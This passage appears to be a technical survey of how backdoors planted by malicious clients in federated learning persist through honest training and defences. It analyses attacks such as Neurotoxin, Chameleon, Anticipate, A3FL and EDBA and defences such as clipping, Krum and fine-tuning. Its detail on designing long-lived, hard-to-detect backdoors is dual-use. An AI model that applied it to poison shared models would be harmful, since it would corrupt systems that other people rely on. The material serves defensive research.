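Fine-tuning on the remaining clients' data generally did not remove such information. The fine-tuned model stayed much more accurate on the most memorised examples than a model retrained from scratch without the departing client. The researchers got much closer to the retrained model by resetting the weights that the remaining clients changed least, often 30 to 40 percent of the total, before fine-tuning. On the hardest group of CIFAR-100 examples with non-IID data, accuracy was 21.7 percent for the retrained model, 27.3 percent for the researchers' model, and between 42.9 and 56.1 percent for six other removal methods.

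The one exception was when the departing client's data shared no information with the remaining data, and there fine-tuning alone was enough. A backdoor fits this exception poorly. Although honest clients have no triggered examples, a triggered photograph is mostly an ordinary photograph, and its target label is usually a class that honest clients also have. The main experiments removed the data of ordinary clients, so they do not settle whether a backdoor resembles the exception, but they do give a defender a reason not to assume that more clean training will be enough.

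### One honest step

The one-weight argument can be made more precise by looking at how a single honest training step changes the backdoor. Let B stand for the backdoor loss, a number that is low when the model reliably gives the attacker's output on triggered inputs. Training on the honest clients' data moves the weights a small distance against the honest gradient h, the direction in which the honest clients' own loss rises fastest. If η is the step size and b is the gradient of the backdoor loss, the standard second-order approximation is

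change in B ≈ −η |b| |h| cos θ + ½ η² κ |h|²

Here |b| and |h| are the lengths of the two gradients and θ is the angle between them. The curvature κ measures how sharply the backdoor loss bends upward along the honest step. A positive total means the backdoor has become weaker.

The first term depends on whether the two tasks move the weights in similar directions. The honest step helps the backdoor if the angle is less than 90 degrees and damages it if the angle is greater. The second term depends on how exact the weights have to be. When curvature is high, the backdoor sits at the bottom of a narrow valley, and a short step in almost any direction raises its loss. The same step makes little difference in a wide, low-curvature valley.

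For example, take a step size of 0.1, an honest gradient of length 1 and a backdoor gradient of length 0.2:

| Angle | Curvature | Angle term | Curvature term | Change in backdoor loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60° | 1 | −0.010 | +0.005 | −0.005 |
| 60° | 4 | −0.010 | +0.020 | +0.010 |
| 90° | 4 | 0 | +0.020 | +0.020 |
| 120° | 4 | +0.010 | +0.020 | +0.030 |

In the second row, the honest clients' training points in a direction that helps the backdoor, but the backdoor still weakens because the step overshoots. Halving the step size to 0.05 would halve the angle term and quarter the curvature term, so both would be 0.005 in size and cancel. An even smaller step would strengthen the backdoor.

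A thoroughly trained backdoor starts near the bottom of its valley, where its gradient is almost zero. The angle term is therefore negligible at first, and the damage comes from curvature. How quickly the backdoor loss grows depends on whether the honest steps point in the same direction. Suppose the curvature is 4 in every direction, the loss starts at zero and each step has a length of 0.1. If all the steps go the same way, the loss is 0.02 after one step, 0.08 after two and 2.0 after ten. Each step climbs further up the side of the valley, so the backdoor gradient grows and points increasingly against the honest one. If the steps go in unrelated directions, they partly cancel, and the loss after ten steps is only 0.2 on average.

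In the 2018 experiments by Bagdasaryan and colleagues, backdoors planted in the very early rounds soon disappeared, while later ones tended to last. Part of the reason may be that early in training the model still has a lot to learn from honest updates, which tend to share a direction, whereas later honest updates largely cancel one another. The study did not measure these properties of the updates, so this explanation is only plausible.

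However, the backdoor loss can rise substantially without lowering the attack success rate. For example, a model with two possible outputs might give the attacker's output whenever its probability is above 50 percent. If that probability falls from 90 to 60 percent on some input, the cross-entropy loss rises from 0.11 to 0.51, but the attack still succeeds. A further fall to 49 percent changes the output. The success rate can therefore stay near 100 percent for many rounds while the backdoor weakens, then drop quickly when the probability falls below 50 percent on many inputs at around the same time.

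On CIFAR-10, Zhang and colleagues measured the curvature of the backdoor loss around the finished backdoored model, both in the most sharply curved direction and summed over all directions. The ordinary attack had the highest curvature on both measures and the shortest lifespan. But the longer-lived backdoors came from a method that also avoids the weights honest clients change most, so either that or the lower curvature could explain why they lasted.

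The approximation also works best for small steps. A federated client may take hundreds of steps before it sends its update, and the server then averages the clients' updates. This average can still replace the single honest step, but the approximation describes the loss near its minimum, so it becomes less reliable as the averaged update gets larger.

### A bound on forgetting

Liang and colleagues turned the same expansion into a guarantee for the attacker. They replace the curvature along the step with an upper limit on the curvature anywhere along it, so that the approximation becomes an inequality:

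change in B ≤ −η |b| |h| cos θ + ½ η² κ |h|²

The backdoor loss cannot rise by more than the right-hand side. If that bound is zero or negative, one step of clean fine-tuning does not weaken the backdoor. The attacker therefore wants an angle below 90 degrees and low curvature.

How could clean training ever help a backdoor? The idea is to make the model give triggered pictures nearly the same features as genuine pictures of the target class. If triggered pictures look like bananas to the model, then a step that improves its recognition of real bananas should also improve its response to the trigger. Liang and colleagues prove that the two gradients do not oppose each other if

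m > κ(G) × ε

where m is the distance between the average features of the target class and those of other pictures, and ε is an upper limit on the distance between triggered pictures and the target class. The factor κ(G) compares how strongly changes in the weights affect the features in the most and least sensitive directions. It is a separate quantity from the curvature κ. If m is 1 and ε is 0.1, the condition holds when κ(G) is 5, because 1 is greater than 0.5. It fails when κ(G) is 20.

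The paper presents this as the first theoretical proof that an attack persists, but the guarantee covers only one step of fine-tuning. To extend it to many steps, the conditions would have to hold again at each new position. The proof also assumes that the weights stay within a small region where the backdoor is well behaved, and that the step is small enough. In the example with an angle of 60 degrees and a curvature of 4, the limit was a step size of 0.05, and a defender can choose a larger one. The theorem allows an angle of exactly 90 degrees, but that is not sufficient because it leaves only the curvature term, which is positive.

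The inequality also limits the loss and does not directly limit the success rate. When its right-hand side is positive, the guarantee no longer applies, but the backdoor will not necessarily fade.

The experimental results are stronger than the theorem. CleanerCLIP, a fine-tuning defence, cut BadCLIP's success rate from 98.8 to 1.6 percent but only reduced that of BadCLIP++ to 96.3 percent. BadCLIP++ survives partly because the attacker controls the model's training and can add loss terms that draw triggered pictures towards the target and keep the curvature low. A federated client can add such terms to its own training, but the server then averages its model with others, so the shared model may not end up at the position in the valley that the proof assumes.

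### A contest between planting and forgetting

*The Power of Backdoor Absorption in Community Training* (Seddik, Souihi and colleagues, 2026) uses a different kind of mathematical model, based on counting training steps rather than on gradients. The owner of the model being trained assigns each step to a randomly chosen member of a community of trainers, some of whom are malicious. The attacker does not know when training will end. This assumption matters because an attacker who knew could plant the backdoor in the final steps and would not need it to persist.

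The model has two main quantities. The injection budget is the number of malicious steps needed to plant a working backdoor. The absorption lifespan is the largest number of consecutive honest steps the backdoor can withstand before its success rate falls below the threshold. "Absorption" is the paper's word for fading through honest training. At any time the system is in one of a limited number of states, such as "three malicious steps completed" or "backdoor working, four honest steps since the last malicious one". The next state depends only on the current one and on who trains next, so the system is a Markov chain.

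Suppose 90 percent of trainers are honest and the absorption lifespan is 10 steps. The backdoor stops working after 11 honest steps in a row. A single malicious step during that run restores it completely and the count starts again. If q is the chance of an honest step, p the chance of a malicious one and π the absorption lifespan, the expected time to absorb the backdoor is

(1 − q^(π+1)) / (p × q^(π+1))

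With these numbers, q^(π+1) is 0.9¹¹, or about 0.314. The expected time is 0.686 / (0.1 × 0.314), or about 22 steps. That is about twice the 11 steps needed without interruptions, even though only one trainer in ten is malicious. With equal numbers of honest and malicious trainers, the expected time would be 4,094 steps.

The round count is again ambiguous. Described in words, the backdoor withstands 10 honest steps and fails at the eleventh. Under the paper's formal definition, the lifespan runs up to the first step below the threshold, so the backdoor would fail at the tenth step. The expected time would then be about 19 steps instead of 22.

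An absorbed backdoor can return, because malicious trainers are still in the community. How often it works in the long run depends on what honest steps do to a partly planted backdoor, and Seddik and colleagues calculate two extremes for an injection budget of 5. If honest steps leave partial progress untouched, one more malicious step is enough to revive an absorbed backdoor, and it works 68.6 percent of the time. If a single honest step wipes out all partial progress, the attacker needs five malicious steps in a row, and the backdoor works only 0.02 percent of the time. The true figure presumably lies somewhere in this very wide range. The formula for absorption is exact, but an owner can't use it to judge how safe the model is without a good estimate of how easily the backdoor can be revived.

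The researchers also ran a simulation with 100 trainers, half of them malicious, and an image classifier trained on CIFAR-10. The trigger was a small patch, and each of the three set-ups ran for 10,000 steps. The attack success rate was 99.8 percent with a single trainer and no community, and 99.5 percent with the community and no other protection. Honest steps suppressed the backdoor from time to time, but malicious steps kept reinserting it. Natural fading therefore helps little when the attacker keeps taking part in training.

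In the third set-up, the owner audited 10 percent of the steps, and the success rate fell to 7.2 percent. Accuracy on ordinary pictures stayed at about 80 percent in all three cases. The simulated audits caught nine out of ten of the malicious updates they examined. Whenever an audit caught one, the owner rejected it and reduced that trainer's weight in the random selection by a fifth.

This defence depends mainly on the penalty. If the owner audits one step in ten and each audit catches 90 percent of malicious updates, only 9 percent of them are stopped overall. If the owner only rejected bad updates, the backdoor would still work 99.9 percent of the time by the paper's formulas, assuming half the trainers are malicious, the absorption lifespan is 10 and partial progress is preserved. Repeated penalties push malicious trainers out of the selection, and the paper proves that their share of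 steps tends to zero.

Even so, the measured drop looks larger than the equations predict. If the simulation applied the penalty as stated, a rough calculation suggests that malicious trainers would still take more than a fifth of the steps at the end of the run. In a related test, the researchers estimated an absorption lifespan of 27 steps. With that share of malicious steps, a run of 28 honest steps would still be rare, so the model predicts that the backdoor would work nearly all the time. The 7.2 percent figure is good evidence that auditing with penalties helped in this simulation, but weaker evidence that the Markov chain explains why.

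Neither the audit nor the arithmetic carries over directly to federated learning. The owner in this model can check a step because the trainers use data that others can also see, but a federated server has no access to its clients' data. The model also has one trainer per step and no averaging. If 10 percent of clients are malicious and the server picks 10 in each round, only about 35 percent of rounds include only honest clients. If each of the remaining rounds fully restored the backdoor, the expected absorption time for a lifespan of 10 rounds would be about 166,000 rounds. That estimate is far too pessimistic, because one ordinary malicious update averaged with nine honest ones would seldom fully restore a faded backdoor, although an enlarged update might if the server accepted it.

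## What makes a backdoor last

Honest clients erase a backdoor when their training changes the weights it depends on, so an attacker who wants it to last must steer that training away from those weights or make it reinforce the backdoor. Researchers proposed several ways to do this between 2020 and 2024, and in their tests each new attack outlasted older ones. In their 2025 benchmark, Dao and colleagues ran several of these attacks under common conditions and found that some of the gains depended heavily on the dataset or on how the malicious clients were organised.

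### Inputs that honest clients rarely have

In 2020, *Attack of the Tails* introduced edge-case backdoors, whose triggers are natural but very rare inputs. A set of examples is "p-edge-case" if each input has a probability of at most p among ordinary inputs, where p is small but above zero. The definition excludes inputs with zero probability because they are easier to detect.

In one test, the attacker labelled photographs of Southwest Airlines planes as trucks. CIFAR-10 contains many planes but none in that airline's colours. Other tests used sevens from old Swedish church records, labelled as ones, and positive tweets about the film director Yorgos Lanthimos, labelled as negative. If no honest client has a picture of a Southwest plane, none directly trains the model to classify it as a plane, though training on other planes can still do so indirectly.

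To check this explanation, the researchers let the attacker hold all, half or a tenth of the rare examples and gave the rest, correctly labelled, to honest clients. In all five tasks the backdoor weakened as the honest clients' share grew, although it was still fairly strong when they held half. But the attacker also had fewer examples each time, so the test doesn't show how much of the weakening came from honest training.

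The paper also gives a theoretical reason to prefer rare inputs. It constructs a backdoor by changing one layer of a network, and the smallest change that could work depends on how far the backdoor inputs are from ordinary ones in that layer's features. Halving that distance doubles the minimum size of the change. This result concerns how hard the backdoor is to plant, but honest training is also less likely to reverse a change that barely affects ordinary inputs.

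The rarity of the inputs that activate a backdoor protects it but also limits its use. Those inputs may all come from one small group of people, and a defence can leave that group worse off. When ten honest clients had correctly labelled Southwest pictures, the aggregation rule Krum, which keeps only the update closest to its neighbours, never selected their updates. It also rejected the attacker's updates. But a more careful version of the attack got past Krum in other tests, and against such an attack Krum could let the backdoor in while excluding the clients whose data would erase it.

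In the 2025 benchmark, an edge-case backdoor had a lifespan of 198 rounds on FEMNIST, a set of handwritten characters grouped by writer, while an ordinary fixed patch lasted 48. On CIFAR-10, the edge-case backdoor had a lifespan of 0 and the patch 263. That 0 is little evidence of how quickly the backdoor fades, because the attack's success rate never rose above 50.5 percent and the lifespan threshold was 50 percent. Dao and colleagues' figures only weakly support their conclusion that edge-case backdoors are generally more persistent. With seven other aggregation rules on FEMNIST, the edge-case backdoor lasted longer under three, the patch under three, and both had a lifespan of 0 under one.

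### Weights that honest clients rarely change

Neurotoxin, the 2022 attack by Zhang and colleagues, works with common inputs and instead looks for weights that honest clients change little. A small number of weights usually account for most of the length of an averaged honest update. The attacker identifies the weights that changed most in the last round and avoids changing them while training the backdoor. This assumes that honest clients will mostly change the same weights in the next round.

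Neurotoxin outlasted the ordinary attack only when the mask, the set of excluded weights, covered a very small share of the model. With a larger mask, the backdoor became too hard to learn using the remaining weights, and this outweighed the extra protection.

In the word-prediction test in which the ordinary attack dropped below 50 percent after 11 rounds, Neurotoxin stayed above that level for 67. Most of its lifespans were between two and five times those of the ordinary attack. The gain was largest for the hardest triggers. The researchers shortened one trigger from three common words to one:

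| Trigger length | Ordinary attack | Neurotoxin |
|---|---|---|
| Three words | 78 | 123 |
| Two words | 54 | 93 |
| One word | 32 | 122 |

A single common word appears in many honest clients' data, so their training keeps changing the weights that process it. The ordinary attack uses those weights, so it fades quickly, while Neurotoxin's lifespan hardly changes. This also fits Wei and colleagues' finding that data memorised from a departed client is stored mostly in weights that other clients barely change.

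A server could respond by applying only the largest changes in each round's combined update, which would discard changes to weights that normally change little. Zhang and colleagues tested such a defence on word prediction. The defence weakened Neurotoxin, but its backdoor still outlasted the ordinary one.

Later tests of Neurotoxin were less favourable. An attacker the server selects at random will seldom have seen the previous round's update, so Wen, Geiping and colleagues (2022), in *Thinking Two Moves Ahead*, estimated the busy weights from the attacker's own clean data. Neurotoxin still outlasted the ordinary attack but took a long time to plant the backdoor. Dao and colleagues point out that the original study measured success on the same poisoned data the attacker trained on, which probably made the backdoor look stronger than it would be on new inputs.

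They also found that Neurotoxin's advantage depends on whether the malicious clients share one dataset. If each has its own data, the clients avoid different weights, and together they change more of the weights that honest clients use. In the original tests, the malicious clients all used the same data. An attacker with full control of the clients could also do this, so the finding matters most for attacks through compromised devices that keep their owners' data.

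### Training that keeps the backdoor alive

*Chameleon* (Dai and Li, 2023) tested which honest data erase a backdoor by removing different classes of pictures from the honest clients' data. The attacker replaced the shared model with one that labelled cars in front of striped walls as birds, and then left. The backdoor lasted much longer when the honest clients had no other pictures of cars, and faded sooner when they had no pictures of birds. Removing any other class made little difference.

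Dai and Li call the ordinary car pictures "interferers" and the bird pictures "facilitators". A car in front of a striped wall still looks like a car, so the model gives it features similar to those of other cars. Honest training links those features to the label "car", which works against the backdoor. Training on birds helps the backdoor if the model gives the triggered cars bird-like features, because it keeps those features linked to the label "bird". Liang and colleagues' later proof about BadCLIP++ relies on the same idea.

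Chameleon exploits both effects. A malicious client first trains the part of the network that produces features. It uses contrastive learning, which draws the features of examples with the same label together and pushes those of examples with different labels apart. Since the attacker has labelled the triggered cars as birds, their features move towards those of the birds and away from those of the other cars. The client then freezes this part of the network and trains the final classifier.

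The best-known results are for CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, with a backdoor that made the model label bicycles on a black background as castles. The table gives lifespans in rounds, with a threshold of 50 percent. A lower Dirichlet parameter means the classes are spread less evenly over the clients. Anticipate, an attack by Wen and colleagues, simulates later rounds of honest training.

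| Attack | Parameter 0.9 | Parameter 0.5 | Parameter 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chameleon | 661 | 261 | 393 |
| Anticipate | 229 | 193 | 137 |
| Neurotoxin | 112 | 230 | 214 |

Chameleon lasted nearly three times as long as the next best attack at 0.9, but only 13 percent longer at 0.5. Dai and Li suggest that attackers may have too few interferers and facilitators to train with when data are uneven, but this would not explain why Chameleon did better at 0.2 than at 0.5, or why Neurotoxin lasted twice as long at 0.5 as at 0.9. Some of the variation may be chance. At 0.9, Neurotoxin also did worse than the ordinary attack, which lasted 133 rounds.

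Chameleon works less well when the trigger varies from picture to picture. On CIFAR-10, the striped-wall backdoor lasted 1,106 rounds, but the one for cars with racing stripes lasted 264. Racing stripes differ more in colour and position, so it is harder for the model to give all the triggered cars similar features. Chameleon still outlasted the three other attacks with racing stripes, the best of which lasted 70 rounds.

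Network depth also affected how long backdoors lasted. In a deeper network, Chameleon's striped-wall backdoor stayed above 40 percent for 567 rounds, about half as long as in the shallower network. Neurotoxin's time above 40 percent fell from 221 rounds to 7.

All these servers limited the length of updates but did not otherwise filter them. In the CIFAR-100 test, adding Krum cut Chameleon's lifespan from 661 rounds to 72, and adding FLAME, which filters updates by clustering and adds noise, cut it to 102. Dai and Li did not design Chameleon to get past such defences. Dao and colleagues found that Chameleon, like Neurotoxin, depends on malicious clients sharing their data, because otherwise they train different feature extractors.

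### Preparing for later rounds

An ordinary attacker trains an update to work as soon as the server applies it. Anticipate instead trains it to work after several more rounds. The attacker simulates some honest clients with its own clean data, averages their updates with the malicious one, and continues the simulation for k rounds. It then adjusts the malicious update to reduce

total loss = sum over simulated rounds 1 to k of (backdoor loss + ordinary loss)

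A change that honest training would soon reverse barely reduces this total, so the attacker does not have to decide in advance which weights or features to avoid.

Wen and colleagues let the attacker take part in 100 rounds (50 in word prediction) chosen at random from the first 500, and continued training after the attack, up to round 2,000 for images. In a plotted run on non-IID CIFAR-10, their attack's success rate stayed at around 65 percent after the malicious updates stopped, compared with 25 percent for the ordinary attack. Over five runs, the gap was smaller, with success rates after the last malicious update averaging 74 and 48 percent. The averages were 31 and 11 percent in word prediction, and 30 and 27 percent in sentiment analysis.

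Simulating more rounds planted the backdoor faster but did not always make it last longer. The success rate at the end of training was highest with an intermediate number of simulated rounds, probably because the simulation becomes less accurate the further it runs, since the attacker's data only roughly resemble other people's. A variant that counted the loss only in the last simulated round produced the most durable backdoor but took longer to plant it, so it might work less well for an attacker with few chances to contribute. Combining Anticipate with Neurotoxin also slowed planting considerably and ended at about the same success rate as Anticipate alone.

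Anticipate works against servers that only limit the length of updates. Krum and an aggregation rule based on medians both stopped it.

Zhang, Jia and colleagues (2023), in *A3FL*, argue that an attacker cannot predict later rounds well, because it knows neither the honest clients' data nor how the server combines the updates. Their attack prepares for an especially bad case by adjusting the trigger. The attacker trains a copy of the shared model to label triggered pictures correctly, and then looks for a trigger that works on both models:

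loss = loss on the current model + λ × loss on the copy

Each loss is low when the model gives the attacker's output, and λ sets the weight of the copy's loss. Honest clients do not know the trigger, so their training should damage the backdoor less than this deliberate unlearning does. That is plausible but not guaranteed, since honest training may change the model in ways the copy does not represent.

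The paper reports that A3FL is much more durable than four earlier attacks. In the later benchmark, its lifespan was 299 of the 300 test rounds on CIFAR-10, but only 40 rounds on FEMNIST. Dao and colleagues attribute the difference to FEMNIST's small grey images, which leave less room to optimise a trigger. They also found an error in A3FL's published code that allowed triggered images to have impossible pixel values. Correcting it made the attack significantly less effective, so the original results are probably too high.

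The long life of an optimised trigger may also not be true persistence. In the benchmark's CIFAR-10 tests, such triggers reached success rates of up to 60 percent before the attacker had poisoned the model, so they were partly exploiting weaknesses that the clean model already had. That part of the success rate involves no planted behaviour for honest training or a removal defence to erase. A test of persistence with an optimised trigger should therefore also report the trigger's success rate on a clean model.

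An attacker can also prepare for unknown updates by finding weights around which the backdoor loss is flat. Anticipate may do this indirectly, because an update that survives many simulated rounds probably does not depend on exact weights. The curvature measurements in the Neurotoxin study are still the closest thing to direct evidence that flatness helps, and they are inconclusive.

### Separating the backdoor from the main task

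Some researchers think backdoors fade because they are too closely tied to the main task. In 2024, Liu and colleagues tried to address this by changing the trigger. An earlier method, the distributed backdoor attack (DBA), cuts a patch into parts and has each malicious client train on one of them. Liu and colleagues' full-combination attack, FCBA, uses every combination of parts except the empty one and the complete patch, and assigns each combination to a different malicious client. Four parts give 2⁴ − 2 = 14 combinations. The researchers use the complete patch only when they test the model.

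The table shows the success rate in percent 120 rounds after the attack:

| Dataset | FCBA | DBA |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 99.5 | 64.6 |
| CIFAR-10 | 79.5 | 70.7 |
| GTSRB (traffic signs) | 57.8 | 1.0 |

To explain the difference, the researchers plotted how the model represented 20 ordinary and 20 triggered pictures of the digit 3. As honest training continued, the two groups gradually mixed with DBA but stayed apart with FCBA. This separation explains less than it seems to, because a model that still labels the two groups differently has to represent them differently somewhere.

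FCBA spreads its poisoned data over 14 rounds, whereas DBA uses 4. In a control experiment, the researchers spread DBA's data over 14 rounds without altering more pixels, and its backdoor lasted longer. Part of FCBA's advantage therefore comes from longer exposure rather than from the combinations. FCBA also needed 14 malicious clients out of 100. Dao and colleagues found that DBA had a lifespan of zero on both CIFAR-10 and FEMNIST when the server selected malicious clients at random, because the parts of the trigger no longer arrived together. They did not test FCBA, which might have the same problem.

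*Enhancing the Effectiveness and Durability of Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning* made separation an explicit goal in 2025. Its attack, EDBA, adjusts the trigger so that the model's output for a picture with the trigger differs as much as possible from its output for the same picture without it. The malicious client then trains the model to give the attacker's label for triggered pictures, and updates the trigger as the shared model changes. This is meant to limit how much honest training on ordinary pictures affects the model's output for triggered ones.

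The EDBA researchers tested the attack's durability on non-IID CIFAR-10 with FLAME as the defence. They removed the malicious clients after 400 rounds and report that EDBA's success rate remained stable for over 1,000 rounds, while the success rates of BadNets and Neurotoxin gradually declined. Adding EDBA's triggers to Neurotoxin and A3FL also made those attacks more durable.

The comparison with Neurotoxin may be unreliable. In the paper's description of its settings, Neurotoxin updates only the top 5 percent of parameters, whereas the original method avoids the parameters that change most. If the experiments followed that description, the baseline was close to the opposite of Neurotoxin. The paper also reports no test of EDBA's optimised triggers on an unattacked model, which would show how much of their success depends on a planted backdoor.

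The main difficulty for a defender is that it may identify the malicious clients too late. FLDetector, which looks for clients whose updates are inconsistent over time, flagged the malicious clients only after they had planted the backdoor. The researchers suggest that servers keep earlier versions of the model so they can undo the influence of any client they later identify as malicious. This worked in preliminary tests but requires extra storage and computation.

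### Can a backdoor be both separate and reinforced?

Chameleon depends on honest training to keep the backdoor alive, while EDBA is meant to stop honest training from affecting it. EDBA moves a triggered picture away from the same picture without the trigger. Chameleon moves it away from its original class and towards the target class. The two strategies are largely compatible, since a triggered car can be far from other cars and close to birds at the same time.

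In the expansion of the backdoor loss, the honest gradient is a sum of contributions from different classes, each of which can help or harm the backdoor. Suppose that in one round bird pictures strengthen a car-to-bird backdoor by 2 units, car pictures weaken it by 3, and everything else has no effect. The total is −1, so the backdoor fades. If the attacker separates triggered cars from ordinary ones well enough to reduce the harm from 3 units to 1, the total becomes +1, and honest training strengthens the backdoor. This example ignores curvature, but the signs match what Dai and Li found when they removed each class.

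If the backdoor were completely separate from honest training, however, birds and cars would each contribute 0, and there would be no reinforcement. Neurotoxin comes closest to this, since training that doesn't change a weight can't maintain it either. In principle, a backdoor could recognise its trigger with weights that honest training barely changes, then produce the target label with weights that it changes a lot, but none of these studies shows that this happens.

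EDBA's backdoor could last because it is separate from what honest clients train, or because honest training reinforces it. The EDBA paper reports that its triggers tend to align with the model's internal features more than ordinary adversarial noise does, although it bases this on how sample pictures look. Repeating Dai and Li's experiment with EDBA, by removing the target class from honest clients' data, would help settle the question. The backdoor should fade sooner if honest training reinforces it, and last about as long as before if it is separate.

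The two aims can still conflict. Dai and Li varied how strongly Chameleon pulls triggered pictures towards the target class. A stronger pull made the backdoor last longer throughout the range they tested when the trigger was artificial, but a moderate pull was best when the trigger was natural. A car with racing stripes looks so much like other cars that the model has trouble separating them, and they think too strong a pull interferes with that separation.

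### The same attack under other conditions

Training conditions can matter more than the method. In the benchmark by Dao and colleagues, an ordinary fixed patch had a lifespan of 263 rounds on CIFAR-10 without any technique to prolong it. In word prediction and sentiment analysis, the model replacement attack from 2018 kept its success rate above 95 percent for all 200 rounds after the attack. By contrast, the ordinary word-prediction attack in the Neurotoxin study dropped below 50 percent in 11 rounds.

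The attackers worked under very different conditions. In the benchmark's language tests, they controlled a tenth of all clients, poisoned all of those clients' examples and enlarged their updates. In the Neurotoxin study, the attacker controlled one client in each round it attacked, and the server limited the length of updates. A backdoor that lasts 200 rounds in one study may therefore be less impressive than one that lasts 67 in another.

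The server's learning rate, the number by which it multiplies the combined update before adding it to the shared model, can also affect how long a backdoor lasts. Dao and colleagues found that with a high rate, a fixed-patch attack succeeded faster, but the backdoor also faded faster once the attack stopped. With a low rate, the backdoor took longer to plant and longer to fade. They recommend an intermediate rate of 0.4 to 0.6, though they tested this only with a fixed patch and plain averaging.

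## Whether stealth and persistence work against each other

A malicious client also chooses its own learning rate, which sets the size of its steps when training the backdoor. In their 2018 image experiments, Bagdasaryan and colleagues found that this choice involved a tradeoff between stealth and persistence. A low rate kept the attacker's model close to the shared one, so the update looked less unusual, but the attack success rate dropped soon after the attack and recovered only later. A high rate prevented the drop but could make the attacker's model look anomalous.

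Their explanation is that with small steps, the attacker finds a backdoored model near the shared one, but most of the models around the backdoored one lack the backdoor. Honest clients take larger steps and soon move the shared model away from it. The attack has still pushed the shared model towards the backdoor, so further training will probably return it to a backdoored version. The word-prediction backdoors did not dip. About 94 percent of that model's weights represent individual words, and clients change these only for words in their own data, so honest training seldom changes the weights for a rare trigger phrase.

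Other results in the same paper don't fit the trade-off well. One way the researchers made backdoors last longer was to lower the learning rate. In an appendix, they lowered it much further on the image task, and the dip disappeared even though the updates were of normal length. A low learning rate can therefore help with both stealth and persistence, at least with one or two malicious clients in a round, as in that test.

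### The argument for a trade-off

The learning-rate observation is a special case of a more general argument:

1. A stronger imprint on the shared model is harder to erase.
2. A stronger imprint requires an update that deviates more from the honest ones.
3. A server can detect a larger deviation more easily.
4. An attacker therefore has to give up some persistence to gain stealth.

The main reason to think that a strong imprint requires a large deviation is that averaging dilutes an update of normal length. When Bagdasaryan and colleagues enlarged the malicious update in word prediction, the backdoor's success rate rose with the update's length. They also planted ten backdoors at once, each with a success rate of at least 90 percent, and the update grew longer as they added backdoors. But the success rate was already high when they enlarged the update only partway, so strength is not simply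 proportional to length.

### Norm clipping

A server can exploit the link between strength and length without deciding which updates are malicious. Norm clipping shortens every update Δ that exceeds a maximum length M:

clipped update = Δ / max(1, |Δ| / M)

Clipping limits each update to a maximum length M. If M is 3, an update 1.5 units long is unchanged, while one 100 units long shrinks to 3 units and keeps its direction. A clipped update's deviation from the average honest update is therefore at most M plus the length of that average.

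*Can You Really Backdoor Federated Learning?* (Sun, Kairouz and colleagues, 2019) tested clipping on digits handwritten by 3,383 people, each treated as a client. The backdoor made the model read certain people's sevens as ones. Each round had 30 clients, one of them malicious in the main test, and the attacker knew the cap on update length. In most rounds, 90 percent of honest updates were shorter than 2 units. A cap of 3 stopped the attack with almost no effect on ordinary accuracy. A cap of 5 did not stop it alone, but worked better when the server also added a little random noise to the weights.

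Bagdasaryan and colleagues had less success with clipping and noise in word prediction. With 1,000 clients in a round, 50 of them malicious, some backdoors still worked well, and settings strict enough to stop them greatly reduced the model's ordinary accuracy. Part of the difference may be that clipping caps each update separately, so 50 attackers who push in the same direction can have 50 times the influence of one. The tasks also differed. Neither test shows that clipping makes a backdoor fade faster once it is in the model, since both measured success while the attackers were still contributing.

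### The gap between two kinds of defence

Fenaux, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Hammer and Anvil*, a paper they later revised, turned the general argument into a theory of which defences work. They define the deviation of an attack as

δ = | expected average honest update − expected average malicious update |

where the bars stand for ordinary Euclidean length. In a model with two weights, suppose that the average honest update is (1, 0) and the average malicious one is (1, 2). They agree on the first weight and differ by 2 on the second, so δ is 2.

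The "anvil" consists of inspection defences and robust aggregation, which should work best against large deviations. Inspection can reject an update that lies far from the others, and robust aggregation limits its influence. The "hammer" is a removal defence that fine-tunes the aggregated model on a small set of clean data. It should work best against small deviations, because a backdoor that has changed the model a lot takes more fine-tuning to undo, and too much fine-tuning on a small dataset makes the model less accurate.

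Suppose that the anvil stops every attack with a deviation above δ₁, and the hammer stops every attack with a deviation below δ₂. An attack can then succeed only if

δ₂ ≤ δ ≤ δ₁

If fine-tuning removes backdoors with deviations below 2 and the server rejects updates with deviations above 5, the attacker has to stay between 2 and 5. If the server instead rejected everything above 1.5, no deviation would work. Fenaux and colleagues conjecture that some pair of defences closes the gap, with δ₂ at least as large as δ₁. An attacker facing such a pair could not achieve both stealth and persistence, because any backdoor strong enough to survive removal would be conspicuous enough for the server to reject.

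The paper supports the two thresholds with informal arguments and does not measure either for any defence. The upper threshold is doubtful for robust aggregation. Norm clipping, for example, shortens a very large update but still adds it to the model. If the cap is loose enough to let a backdoor in, the backdoor will get in however far the update deviates.

### Which combinations held

Fenaux and colleagues tested the theory on an image classifier trained on CIFAR-10 with 20 clients, up to eight of them malicious. The attackers knew the server's rule, its settings and every honest update in the round before sending their own. Broadly, they made their updates as strong as each defence allowed.

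The removal defence was a fine-tuning method the researchers adapted for federated models. Used alone, it removed an ordinary backdoor planted by one client, but when one client used a stronger attack, the backdoor still had a success rate of 87 percent. This directly supports the premise that a more strongly imprinted backdoor is harder to remove, at least by fine-tuning.

The table shows how many malicious clients it took to defeat each of six other defences, alone and combined with fine-tuning. The last two columns give results for the combination, using the smallest number of malicious clients that defeated it, or eight if no number tested did. Multi-Metrics keeps the 30 percent of updates that look most typical on three measures of distance. Median of means splits the updates into random groups, averages each group, and takes the median of those averages for each weight.

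| Defence | Attackers needed, alone | Attackers needed, with fine-tuning | Attack success (%) | Clean accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLAME | 2 | more than 8 | 13.7 | 74.9 |
| Krum | 1 | more than 8 | 26.9 | 76.0 |
| Multi-Metrics | 4 | more than 8 | 35.5 | 79.6 |
| Norm clipping | 1 | 4 | 67.9 | 83.5 |
| Median of means | 2 | 2 | 84.7 | 79.1 |
| Repeated median of means | 2 | 2 | 94.3 | 81.2 |

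The three combinations that held all include a rule that can reject whole updates, while the three that failed use rules that only limit an update's influence. This fits the doubt about whether those limiting rules have an upper threshold. Fine-tuning did not raise the number of attackers needed to defeat either version of median of means. The successful combinations also held with non-IID data and on the MNIST digits.

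The researchers say their attacks break 13 existing defences, but they tested only seven, including their own fine-tuning method, and expect the other six to fail for similar reasons. FLAME is itself a combination of clustering, clipping and noise, and they count it among the defences that cover mostly one side of the gap.

All three successful combinations require the server to see individual updates, so they do not work with standard secure aggregation. Norm clipping works with secure aggregation if clients prove that their updates are within the cap, and fine-tuning needs only the finished model. A server could therefore use both under secure aggregation, but in these tests four malicious clients out of 20 were enough to defeat that combination.

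### The price of closing the gap

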